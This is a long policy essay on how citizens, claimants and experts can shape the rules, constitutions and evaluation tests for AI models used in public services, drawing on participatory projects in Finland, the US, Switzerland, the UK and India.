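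Härkönen and colleagues advise future organisers to settle the filter only after voting has closed, when they know how many people took part and how good the statements are. This advice is risky if organisers can already see the votes. A city could check the turnout, publish the filter, and only then look at how people voted.

### What the filter removed

The filter removed many statements on the questions where an agency would most need guidance. One was that AI may support decisions in child protection. Another was that AI may make decisions widely in public services as long as the people concerned can always ask a human for a correction. The two groups clearly disagreed on both. The rulebook therefore leaves these questions to officials, who might easily mistake the lack of a rule for permission.

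The filter also gave the smaller group a veto. Across the two groups, about 77% of voters agreed that AI must not make decisions about people's livelihood, legal protection or health, but the statement failed because only 45% of the AI-positive voters supported it. Such a filter is meant to protect minorities, but here it protected people who were comfortable with AI rather than those with most to lose from a bad decision. A city could instead apply the filter to claimants and other residents, rather than to groups found by software. It would need to include a background statement such as "I have claimed benefits in the past five years", which the Finnish dialogue did not have.

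The filter could remove a statement even when there was no serious disagreement about it. It dropped one saying that a chatbot should be exemplary in its politeness and helpfulness, which would have been one of the easier ones to turn into an instruction. Sitra also left about fifteen late statements out of its separate analysis because they had less time to collect votes.

Härkönen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can exaggerate consensus, and consider the analysis of disagreements more important for public debate than the filtered list. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) offers a way to measure this problem. It measures both consensus and how far the most neglected opinion is from anything in the selection. A filter that discards every divisive statement would probably do badly on the second measure, because people with strong views on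 child protection would find nothing close to their position.

### How experts wrote the rulebook

Experts turned the 61 statements into rules, using ChatGPT 5.0 to analyse the statements and propose wording. Härkönen and colleagues say the experts had to use quite a lot of interpretation and discretion. The votes showed which statements were popular but not which were more important, so the experts had no ranking to follow when two statements conflicted.

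For example, one statement required private data to be processed physically within Finland. Many AI systems run on cloud servers in other countries, so a strict rule would have excluded them. Another statement favoured European language models over Chinese and American ones, which implies that a model from another European country would be acceptable. The experts had to decide how to reconcile the two statements, and citizens had no part in that decision.

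Other statements were too general to instruct a model. Härkönen and colleagues give the example of the belief that AI's benefits in health and social care outweigh its risks if someone guides its development responsibly. This was one of the organisers' own opening statements.

The experts dealt with general statements by writing several kinds of rules. The rulebook contains a system prompt, ten checks on what users ask, fifteen checks on what the model answers, and separate guidelines for developers and for the organisations that use AI. Using several kinds of rules was sensible because many citizens wanted things that no prompt can deliver. Reaktor's Marko Aalto, who co-wrote the memorandum, told Sitra that "direct guidance of AI alone will only address some of the needs", and that the most effective way to control a system is to control the data and tools it can access.

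The memorandum does not show which statement produced which rule, so the experts' work is hard to check. Only 50% of AI-positive voters agreed that environmental impact must be a criterion in procurement, so that statement failed the filter. Yet the guidelines include a rule that organisations assess environmental impact when they buy AI. The rule may have come from a different statement that passed, or ChatGPT or an expert may have added it because such guidelines usually contain one. A column giving the source of each rule would have shown where it came from.

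### How precise the rules are

OpenAI's working standard, that two readers should agree on whether an answer follows a rule, is a useful test. The Finnish system prompt opens by telling the model to "operate on principles that reflect the views of the majority of Finns". This instruction fails the test because the model would have to guess what those views are. It also claims more than the dialogue can support, since the participants were not a representative sample and the memorandum's foreword warns that the findings do not describe a single public opinion.

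"Do not present certain information in uncertain situations" is better, despite the awkward translation. If the woman who cleaned for cash asked whether her earnings were low enough to ignore, and the assistant answered with a confident "yes" without knowing the amount, most readers would agree that it broke the rule. But most developers already want their models to behave this way, so the rule may not change much.

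The instruction "Do not collect, share or infer sensitive information" is probably too broad for a benefits office, even though it looks precise. Entitlement often depends on someone's health, income or household. A model that applied the rule literally could not ask about these and would have to send the user to a form or a caseworker. Some claimants would prefer that, but whoever wrote the rule may not have intended it.

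One of the most exact rules, a check on answers, rejects any answer claiming that people have no right to see, correct or delete data about themselves. A grader could apply this easily, but it would sometimes block true answers. EU data-protection law lets authorities keep records they need for their legal duties, so an assistant may have to tell a claimant that the agency can't delete her payment history. A lawyer would probably have caught this, which is a point in favour of expert review.

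The rulebook also does not resolve the invented city's main dispute. An assistant could open with either the duty to declare or the warning about transcripts and arguably comply. Citizens who never discussed a particular service could hardly have decided which of two sentences in it should come first. Härkönen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend a narrower subject, such as health care, because it would produce more concrete rules.

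### No test and no agency

The organisers told participants that they would use the material to test the idea of a rulebook in a language model. The project's stated goals included testing the technical rules and building a library of prompts from the rules that worked. The memorandum prints the rules as examples but reports no test results, so it gives no evidence that the system prompt would change a model's answers. The team could have run a basic, inexpensive test by putting the same few hundred questions to a model with and without the prompt and asking some of the participants to compare the answers.

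No public agency had agreed to use the rules, either. Härkönen and colleagues explain that the project was an early experiment, and they advise others to find a partner that will commit to the results from the start. Without one, participants had less influence than people in an ordinary consultation, where an official at least has a decision to make. On the page that introduced the dialogue, *What do you think about AI, Finland?*, Sitra describes a model that follows citizens' views as only a longer-term goal.

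The team's conclusions give some support to defenders of expert drafting. The team found that Finnish law already addressed most of the concerns citizens raised and that people did not know this, so it mainly recommended giving the public more information about how agencies use AI. But a dialogue about AI in general was likely to produce general principles, many of which legislators have already written into law. Claimants discussing one assistant might well raise problems that no statute covers.

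Härkönen and colleagues also suggest that a panel of citizens and experts could interpret unclear statements and rank conflicting ones, and that citizens could review the finished rules. The review seems more valuable, because it is the only step where citizens could check whether the experts had understood them. Kirsi Hantula, another co-author of the memorandum, makes a more modest case for the platform, Voxit, in Interoperable Europe's *Finnish innovation fund tailors open source tool to support European digital democracy* (2026). She describes it as most useful at the start of a decision, when policymakers want to know where people agree and differ. The Finnish results fit that description better than the idea of citizens writing rules for a model.

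### Chain of Alignment

An American experiment had already tried to solve the problem of vague statements by asking the public only for aims, not rules. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chain of Alignment* that when people judge a rule, they mix up what they want with what they predict the rule will do. Two people may both want a user in crisis to survive and still disagree about what a chatbot should tell him. The researchers therefore had mental-health experts write rules to achieve the public's aims.

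They covered three kinds of conversation: general information, non-urgent problems and emergencies. About 300 Americans first submitted more than 1,000 statements proposing good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. Only about ten people voted on each statement, and the researchers used a model to predict the missing votes. GPT-4 turned the statements with the broadest support into draft aims, and about seven experts edited them in a workshop. About 300 other people then voted on the edited aims. The researchers kept an aim if more than 75% of these voters supported it overall and more than 66% supported it in every demographic group, cut-offs they call "somewhat arbitrary".

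Between 96% and 98% of participants supported each of the three final sets of aims. Support was at least 92% in every group the researchers examined, including both political parties. A previous process, in which people voted on a policy for how a model should behave, reached only 76% support. Konya and colleagues suspect that support was higher this time because the process separated aims from predictions. Another likely reason is that the aims were hard to oppose. One, for example, was that the user "develops a better understanding of the issue or diagnosis". The participants were also unusually keen on AI, as 29% were more excited than concerned about it, compared with 10% in a national survey.

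For each kind of conversation, the experts then produced between 9 and 27 rules, partly from GPT-4's suggestions. Several experts judged whether each rule would help or hurt each aim. A rule's weight was the share who thought it would help minus the share who thought it would hurt, averaged over all the aims. To score an answer, GPT-4o rated how well it followed each applicable rule, from −1 to 1, and the researchers took the weighted average. For example, if an answer fully followed a rule with a weight of 0.6 and half broke one with a weight of 0.2, its score would be:

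(1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) ≈ 0.63

Experts also rated 65 answers directly against the aims, and the automatic scores had a correlation of 0.84 with their ratings. The score ranked an answer that the experts considered consistent with the aims above one that they did not about 96% of the time. This is a good result for a small test, and it shows that a model can imitate experts' judgement, but it does not show that the public would have judged the answers in the same way. Rules that the experts personally supported were no more helpful than other rules in predicting the ratings, and if anything were slightly less helpful.

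Konya and colleagues suggested using the scores to train models, monitor them in use and check them before release, but in this study they only scored answers. Far more capable models have since replaced GPT-4o, so grading is probably a smaller obstacle now, but the division of labour remains a problem. The Finnish project ended up with a similar division a year later, with citizens supplying mostly general values and experts writing the rules. It lacked two of the American checks: a public vote on an edited version of its aims, and a group of experts to rate each rule against them.

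The public did not vote on the rules themselves in either project, though rules can contain value judgements too. One of the American aims for emergencies was that the user avoids impulsive actions. A matching rule required the model to avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling someone to leave a partner. The rule is reasonable after an ordinary quarrel, but someone with a violent partner may need that advice without having asked for it. The experts decided how to weigh caution against safety, which is partly a question of values.

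The public ranked the aims by importance, but the score gives them all equal weight. For the benefits assistant, this would leave out the information that matters most. Claimants and officials might both approve almost unanimously of "users declare their earnings on time" and "users can get independent advice before they disclose anything", but the order of the assistant's first two sentences depends on which aim they consider more important. A city that borrowed the method should therefore weight the aims by the participants' ranking, and report the claimants' ranking separately from everyone else's.

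## Whether models built on public input behave differently

The most direct evidence on whether public input changes a model's behaviour is still a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. They trained one model on principles from the public and another on principles Anthropic had written. The Finnish team reported no tests of its rules, and Konya and colleagues used theirs only to score answers.

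### From votes to a constitution

The participants were 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants proposed 1,127 statements on Polis, and 275 remained after moderation. Moderators removed demands that this kind of training could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity. The researchers took the statements with the highest group-aware consensus, merged duplicates and rewrote the statements as instructions for choosing between two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

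The public constitution had 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58, and roughly half the ideas overlapped. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. They also described good behaviour more often than bad. Some were too vague to be much use. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* includes "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which could not help a model decide between two answers about cash earnings.

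*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The consensus score limits this, but the software found only two opinion groups, so a smaller minority such as benefit claimants could still be outvoted within both.

### How the two models scored

Huang and colleagues trained both models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges which of two answers better follows a principle, and developers train on those judgements. Both models had the same original training data, settings and random seeds, and differed only in their constitutions.

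| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

For the two ratings, people chatted with two models at once and chose the answers they preferred. The ratings work like those in chess, so a lead of D points implies that raters choose the leading model with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), or about 53% for a lead of 22 points. Raters therefore found the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, but the difference was barely significant.

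The models differed most clearly on a test of social bias. In this test, a model is given questions without enough information to answer them, such as which of two people, one old and one young, is forgetful. A biased model picks the person who fits the stereotype. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which the public's principle on disability may explain.

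The improvement could also come from a general tendency to decline questions. The public model declined to answer questions from political opinion surveys more often, which made its answers 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every American political group. The same tendency may make it more likely to answer that it can't tell who is forgetful.

The public model was not always more reticent, though. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept it as real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers wrote prompts like this one to bring out differences, so the answers are only illustrations.

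### What one training run can show

The constitutions are the obvious explanation for the differences, because the researchers kept everything else the same, but they trained only one model on each, so nobody knows how much the scores would change if they repeated the training. Using the same random seeds doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the two runs diverge once the models start choosing different answers. If the nine categories of bias were independent coin tosses, the public model would show less bias in all nine only once in 512 tries, but they are not independent, because a chance tendency to avoid guessing would lower the bias in all of them.

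Even if the text caused the difference, the reason may be how it was edited rather than who wrote it. The researchers merged duplicates in the public constitution but left the repetition in Anthropic's, where "harmless" appears six times. This may be why raters found the model trained on Anthropic's slightly more harmless. To isolate the effect of public authorship, researchers would need several public constitutions and several expert ones, all edited in the same way.

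Models with similar scores on standard tests can also behave differently. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared two short, automatically generated constitutions, one inferred from people's choices between answers and the other based on their written reasons and statements of values. Models trained on the two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and bias. But when given 100 hostile prompts, the model with the inferred constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of its answers, compared with 11% for the other. The researchers classified the answers themselves, and neither constitution was drafted by experts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that standard tests miss a lot about how models behave.

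Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) builds one from the 75 public principles, with 40 questions for each principle and AI models ranking the answers. It uses this measure to compare models, including some trained on human feedback weighted to resemble the American population. The measure is useful, but one of the principles is to choose the response that is "most acceptable", which it does not define, so the ranking depends on how the judging model interprets the phrase.

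The experiment is also limited as evidence about public services because its participants were a sample of the general public, not people who depended on a particular service, and none of its tasks came from one. The benefits assistant would get the same score on a knowledge test whether it opened with the warning about transcripts or the duty to declare. Anthropic has also replaced its 58 short principles with a long document that explains its reasoning, so a comparison from 2023 can't show what public authorship would change today.

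### Rules from four communities

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind sought rules from people whom AI systems are more likely to harm. They held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans. Each group drew on one of four communities: women, Latino, African American or Southeast Asian people. Participants discussed invented chatbot conversations, which the researchers had picked because they were neither clearly acceptable nor clearly offensive. Two of the researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules were faithful to the comments.

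The researchers then sorted these rules and the published rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2 into ten categories. A rule could belong to more than one category. The table shows four of the categories, each as a share of all the category labels a set of rules received.

| Category | Communities | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
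| Impartiality | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Respect for rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

The communities were interested in impartiality, as were participants in the public constitution project, even though the two projects used different people and methods. This makes it more likely that developers at the time were paying too little attention to it.

One of the conversations resembles benefits advice. A user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot says that their five years as a software engineer disqualify them. Participants objected that the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion from very little information and could put someone off applying. A benefits assistant could also put a claimant off by telling her too confidently that she doesn't qualify.

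The lack of rules about rights is harder to interpret, because the conversations were mostly about offensive or prejudiced speech and participants had little reason to bring up privacy. Experts who checked the rules against legal and human rights standards found some tensions, which is another reason to have a lawyer review whatever claimants write.

Participants did not propose rules themselves or have to agree on them, and nobody trained a model on the result. Bergman and colleagues accept that it "remains to be seen" whether community rules reduce harm better than developers' rules do.

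### OpenAI's survey of 2025

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the public's judgements with the company's existing specification, the Model Spec. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, all of whom could read English. They did not read the Model Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, explained their choices, and wrote their own scoring criteria. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.

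On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. They disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the automated version, a model searched for patterns, generated new wording, and tested whether rankings based on that wording were closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked them against the reasons participants had given. The researcher noticed points the automated process missed, such as that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

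OpenAI decided which proposals to accept after weighing them internally against safety policy, planned product changes, and risks that the survey had not covered. It adopted some, postponed others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Political persuasion and erotica seem to have been the difficult areas. OpenAI worried that permissive rules on persuasion might allow mass manipulation, and noted that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety. It also says that the higher a rule ranks in the Model Spec, the less likely public input is to change it. The exercise was therefore a consultation, although OpenAI published the data, which agencies seldom do when they consult the public.

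OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure it understood their views correctly. Participants also judged each case separately, without weighing one principle against another. This would be a serious problem for the rule on cash earnings, because a claimant might rank a reassuring answer first without considering that it delays her declaration and lets the debt grow.

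### Two readings of 80% agreement

Defenders of expert drafting can take the figure as evidence that experts already track public values fairly well, but it is also compatible with the criticism that averaging across people hides their disagreements.

Suppose agreement means putting two answers in the same order, so that a coin toss would score 50%. The Model Spec could then reach 80% agreement with participants in very different ways. For example, 80% of people might prefer the same answer in every pair, with the Model Spec always matching the majority. No single set of rules could do better, and two participants chosen at random would agree with each other 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Alternatively, participants might be unanimous while the Model Spec gets one pair in five wrong, in which case the experts have missed something that everybody wants. Researchers could find out which case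 is closer to the truth by using OpenAI's data to calculate how often participants agreed with each other.

As on a panel that matches the whole city, a small group can also disappear into the average. If claimants were 5% of the participants and agreed with the Model Spec only half the time, agreement among everyone else would need to be just 81.6% to keep the total at 80%:

0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 81.6% ≈ 80%

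In one of the projects that OpenAI funded, every session included a few people who felt strongly that an assistant should not refuse certain questions, and majority voting overrode them. Several of the funded teams also found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day, so a single survey may soon be out of date.

The ranking model had already been trained on human preferences, so it might have favoured the answers people usually like regardless of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably affected how the model interpreted the text. A simple check would be to rerun the ranking without the Model Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be very weak evidence about the experts who wrote the rules.

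The optimistic reading is most convincing for honesty and fairness, where agreement was high. It is much less convincing for a benefits office, because OpenAI did not design the survey to find out whether claimants differ from other people.

### Switzerland's public model

Apertus is a language model that two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with the national supercomputing centre and released in September 2025. The project team wrote a charter of 11 articles for it. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report, describes the charter as drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. The team then asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article. Excluding neutral answers, agreement averaged 97.3% and was lowest, at 92.6%, for an article against giving advice that requires a professional licence.

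The team concluded that the charter captures "shared Swiss values". The survey doesn't really support this, because many of the articles, such as the one on giving clear, accurate and useful answers, would be popular anywhere. Residents ranked verified facts and sound reasoning as most important. They ranked collective decision-making, which is closer to the Swiss traditions the team cites, relatively low.

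The survey also offered no alternative charter, so Swiss residents could approve of every article and still prefer a different charter. In a study by Bell and colleagues, people who rated single principles from the study's two constitutions showed little preference for either. But 41 of 51 other people who compared the constitutions as a whole preferred the one based on reasons and values.

The survey covered the charter's text, not the model's answers. To apply the charter, the team had Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, score answers from 1 to 9. They tested this judge by having the same model make good answers steadily worse and checking whether the scores fell. Passing this test shows that the judge can recognise a bad answer, but it may still not interpret neutrality as Swiss people do. Project co-lead Schlag (2026) confirms in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global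 Sovereign AI* that the training used no direct human feedback. Schlag describes the charter as the team's "current view".

The team plans to open the charter to wider participation. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), which announced Apertus 1.5 in July, reports that the new version follows the charter more closely and that the charter is now called the Apertus Charter. The announcement does not mention public redrafting. In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva brought 40 citizens together for four days to discuss AI in general, and a similar group could revise the charter.

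An agency that adopted Apertus would still have to check its own version. In SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, the AI ethicist Ning Wang warns that the model's values may drift each time someone adapts it. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports more than a hundred adapted versions.

### A blind comparison for one service

None of these projects ran a single public service under two specifications and asked the people affected to judge the answers. Such a comparison would be technically easy. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* describes a test of Apertus and an OpenAI model on ZüriCityGPT, a public-sector chatbot. A city could instead keep the same model and change the specification.

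For the benefits assistant, the city could collect 200 real questions from claimants and remove identifying details. The same model would answer each question under the officials' specification and under one that claimants had helped to write. It would also answer with neither, to show whether the specifications changed its answers. Legal experts would mark factual errors, since a claimant might otherwise choose a pleasant answer that was wrong about the law. Claimants who had not helped to write either specification would then see pairs of answers in random order and choose the one they would rather have received.

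The judges would not know which specification was behind an answer, though an opening warning about transcripts would be a strong hint. The researchers should ask them afterwards to guess which one it was. If most guessed correctly, some of their choices may have reflected loyalty to other claimants.

If 100 claimants each judged 20 pairs, a 55% to 45% split would be fairly good evidence about these two texts, but not about how claimants and officials draft in general.

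Officials should judge the same pairs under the same conditions. If they mostly chose the same answers as claimants, that would support the view that experts already know what the people affected want. If they differed mainly on a few subjects, such as sanctions or privacy, the city would know which rules most needed claimants' involvement.

The city should report results separately for claimants who have had a penalty, so that an average doesn't hide their views. It would still need a trial of what users do afterwards, because the woman who cleaned for cash might prefer the answer that worried her least and then miss the deadline.

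## Who writes the tests that a public-service AI must pass

A city decides whether to buy an assistant, launch it or send it back for correction largely based on test results, so whoever writes the tests has a good deal of power over the rules. Sometimes the tests are written first. *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, from Propel, a company that builds products for people on SNAP (the American food-benefits programme), quotes advice from Amanda Askell of Anthropic to write the tests and then "find a system prompt that passes them". A vendor that worked this way might keep rewording the claimants' rules until the assistant passed a test the claimants had never seen.

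### Accurate answers and useful answers

Propel's favourite test question is whether someone with $10,000 in the bank can get SNAP. When the company wrote its guide in 2025, the federal limit on savings was $2,750, or $4,250 for households with an elderly or disabled member, but only 13 states still applied the limit to most people. An answer that gave only the federal figure would be accurate but could discourage someone who qualified from applying, so Propel requires answers to explain that most applicants face no limit. Propel also notes that a state agency and a legal-aid lawyer might want different answers to the same question, because the agency has to think about all its clients and the lawyer about one.

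The same problem could arise with the benefits assistant. Suppose the woman who cleaned for cash earned so little that her benefit won't change, but she still has to declare the money within 28 days. The table shows three answers she might get and what she does after each.

| Answer | Accurate? | Her opinion that evening | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the duty, deadline and penalty, but not the fact that small earnings leave her benefit unchanged | Yes | Poor | She takes fright and drops her claim |
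| Says small earnings usually leave benefit unchanged, links to the form and gives the deadline as "about a month" | Partly | Good | She declares the money and keeps her benefit |
| Says she need not declare such a small sum | No | Good | She gets a penalty |

The first answer ranks highest on the criterion "accurate", but only the second meets the criterion "did not leave me worse off". The woman can't apply that second criterion on the evening she reads the answer, when the second and third answers look equally good to her.

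### Criteria from experts

The best-known test with expert criteria is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it, and physicians wrote the criteria for its 5,000 health conversations. The best models' average scores had doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was still about a third below that average. They were unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. Models have improved a lot since then, but one with a high average score can still give a few dangerous answers.

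Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* is closer to what a benefits office needs. It has 459 questions about SNAP and 2,931 criteria, which policy experts validated. One model plays the claimant, the tested model answers, and a third judges the responses. In October 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 5, met 77% of the criteria.

Every criterion counts equally, so an answer that meets six out of seven scores 86% even if the one it misses is the deadline. The judge model's verdicts matched the experts' on 100 of 124 criteria, or 81%. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often two experts would agree with each other.

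An assistant may also lose marks for following a rule that claimants have good reason to want. Models met 28% of the criteria on average in a single reply without web search. Web search alone raised this to 33%, and a longer conversation to 53%. Vals AI attributes the larger gain to follow-up questions, though a longer conversation also gives a model more chances to mention whatever the criteria require. The claimant's draft bars the assistant from asking how much the woman earned, so an assistant that followed it would probably lose marks, and it could not earn any for keeping her remarks out of the agency's records.

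Experts also choose the questions, which may not match what people ask. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 770 difficult SNAP questions, with topics based on errors that government reviewers had found in real cases. The caseworkers who answered part of the test said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work with clients.

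### Criteria from the public

Participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey also produced criteria, which *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) analyses and publishes. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write their own, which nobody else rated. The researchers used models to remove unclear or irrelevant entries, leaving about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

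Many of the criteria conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion required the model to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another required it to include the Islamic context. The researchers therefore made a shorter set, with up to four criteria per prompt, chosen for high ratings and compatibility. Even these can conflict. For a parent who wanted to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, one criterion required a neutral tone without personal opinions, and another required the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones.

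In the full set, the weight of a criterion depends on its average rating r and the number of people n who rated it:

weight = r × n^(1/4)

If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 has the same weight. This could help a claimant who noticed something everyone else missed, but it also gives a lot of influence to anyone who rates a bad idea highly.

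Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the criteria predict what people prefer by asking 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank three answers to each of up to 20 prompts. The three were the answer that participants had originally liked best and two rewritten versions of it. Individuals preferred the answer with the higher score in a little over 60% of comparisons, and the scores matched the group's average ranking in about 75% of pairs. The individual figure is lower partly because participants disagreed with one another.

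The 75% may be too high, since the researchers had written one of the three answers to fit the criteria. On the original answers, the scores matched the group's ranking in only 58% to 61% of pairs, although the two sets of answers are not strictly comparable. Small differences in score predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance. The public's criteria therefore contain some information about what people want, but a city shouldn't use them to choose between two assistants with similar scores. Hitzig and colleagues describe the criteria mainly as a research tool. They used them to compare five versions of GPT-5 but do not name a decision that the criteria changed.

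### Residents' criteria in Cambridgeshire

In Cambridgeshire, England, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, consulted residents before choosing which joint projects between researchers and councils to fund. In November 2025, 95 residents spent five days online discussing possible uses of AI, and 29 of them then met for a workshop, according to ai@cam's *AI in Local Government* (2026). Their views informed the criteria for choosing projects.

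ai@cam's *Local Government AI Accelerator* lists five criteria: public benefit, technical feasibility, the strength of the partnership with a council, the potential to expand to other councils, and what people could learn from the project. Residents' expectations about human oversight, transparency and accessibility appear as part of the first. Applicants for the grants of up to £25,000 also had to explain how their project dealt with residents' concerns. ai@cam suggested points to consider, such as how a service would continue if the AI failed.

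This probably changed what applicants wrote, but its effect on who got the money is much less clear, because ai@cam doesn't report that residents scored the bids or that any bid failed for ignoring residents.

In May 2026, 26 of the residents returned to examine the six winning projects. They liked a tool that helps planning staff process maps, and called it a sensible use of AI. They had more doubts about one that predicts which social housing will need repairs. One participant said that tenants already report problems, "but then nothing happens". Others asked how a council with a backlog could also do repairs in advance. None of the five criteria directly covered whether a council had the resources to act on a system's output. People may need to see what passes a test before they can tell what the test is missing, so a city should let claimants revise their criteria after a first round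 of results.

Residents' judgements also depended on what the researchers told them. ai@cam's *Building AI for public services like public infrastructure* (2026) reports that residents changed their assessments when they learned that several projects used small, specialised systems instead of large chatbots. This was reasonable, but the project leads supplied much of the information themselves, and a vendor seeking a contract could inform residents less honestly.

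### A community-built test in India

In India, community members wrote the test questions and scored the answers. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, describes how 14 civil-society organisations first explained what people in their communities ask about health, law, education and money. Paid workers then drew on their own lives to write 23,785 questions in 11 languages. One worker asked how to change gynaecologists without awkwardness, because her current one told her mother everything.

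The community had less control over the criteria, which researchers wrote with advice from the organisations. Similarly, in the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, the organisers define criteria such as clarity and accuracy, and local workers apply them.

The workers did influence the test in one important way. In a pilot on health questions, described in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), workers struggled to judge whether answers were factually correct. The later test therefore asked whether they would trust the answer completely, trust it after checking, or want an expert to look at it. People can answer that question, but it measures trust rather than accuracy, and they may completely trust a false answer that sounds confident.

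GPT-5's ranking also depended heavily on how the researchers asked for judgements. It came last of 14 models when workers scored answers one at a time, but second when they chose between two answers. AI judges ranked it first with both methods. Only 0.25 points on a three-point scale separated the best and worst models in the individual scoring, so GPT-5's last place means less than it seems to. Still, a buyer who looked only at those scores would have rejected a model that did very well in the paired comparisons.

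It isn't clear that Samiksha has changed anyone's choice of model. The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped to run Samiksha, says in *Democracy and AI* that AI labs and several governments have used its work, but this claim covers all its projects and doesn't show that a particular test changed a purchase. The most likely users are the civil-society organisations themselves, since seven of the 14 already ran chatbots. Claimants elsewhere could also write their own tests. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* describes Weval, an open platform for tests on subjects such as mental health and regional law.

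### Whether the public judges better than it drafts

People who can't write a good rule may still be able to tell whether a service helped them. This is harder when the service gives advice, because advice can be wrong without seeming so.

Gosciak and colleagues gave 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP to 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles, who had about four years' experience on average. A control group had no help and got 49% right. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set between 53% and 100%. Caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots got 76% right.

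Wrong suggestions, however, cut caseworkers' accuracy on the easy questions by two-thirds, so many of them accepted bad advice on questions they could probably have answered alone. They also rejected good advice, since those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65% on the hard questions. The researchers had asked participants not to look anything up, so caseworkers on the job might catch more errors. But if trained people have this much trouble, claimants are unlikely to notice a wrong deadline just by reading an answer.

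Experts can make the opposite mistake and approve correct advice that users cannot follow. At workshops Bhat and colleagues held with civil-society experts, finance specialists objected that many answers assumed users had access to a formal bank, when many people in their communities borrow informally. Health specialists warned against suggesting yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, because frightened people might try the remedy and delay treatment. Fact-checking might not catch either problem.

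The people who spotted these problems were also experts, but they worked closely with the communities concerned. Propel's criterion on savings came from a specialist too. Experts who know how people live can therefore recognise unusable advice, but other experts may overlook it. In the Quebec trial, for example, professionals who deliberated without patients never made timely appointments a priority.

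Claimants can judge the results of an AI's advice, but they often can't tell whether the advice is correct. A claimant knows whether she understood it, could act on it, and ended up with a penalty, but she may not know it was false until the penalty arrives. A sensible city would have benefits lawyers check the facts and claimants judge whether they could follow the advice, and would reject any answer that failed either check. Adding the two scores would be a mistake, because friendly wording could then make up for a wrong deadline.

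This division leaves some criteria unsettled. For example, whether an answer fails if it omits the warning about transcripts depends partly on what the city owes claimants, and a lawyer has no special authority on that unless the law requires the warning.

### Comparing the tests with what happens

A city could find out whose criteria work best by checking them against later events. Before launch, separate groups of claimants, benefits lawyers and other residents would each write criteria for the assistant. Officials and claimants would agree on a short list of outcomes that both consider bad, such as an avoidable penalty or an eligible person giving up a claim. After launch, an independent researcher would follow consenting users for six months. People who did not know the outcomes would then score the assistant's saved answers against each group's criteria.

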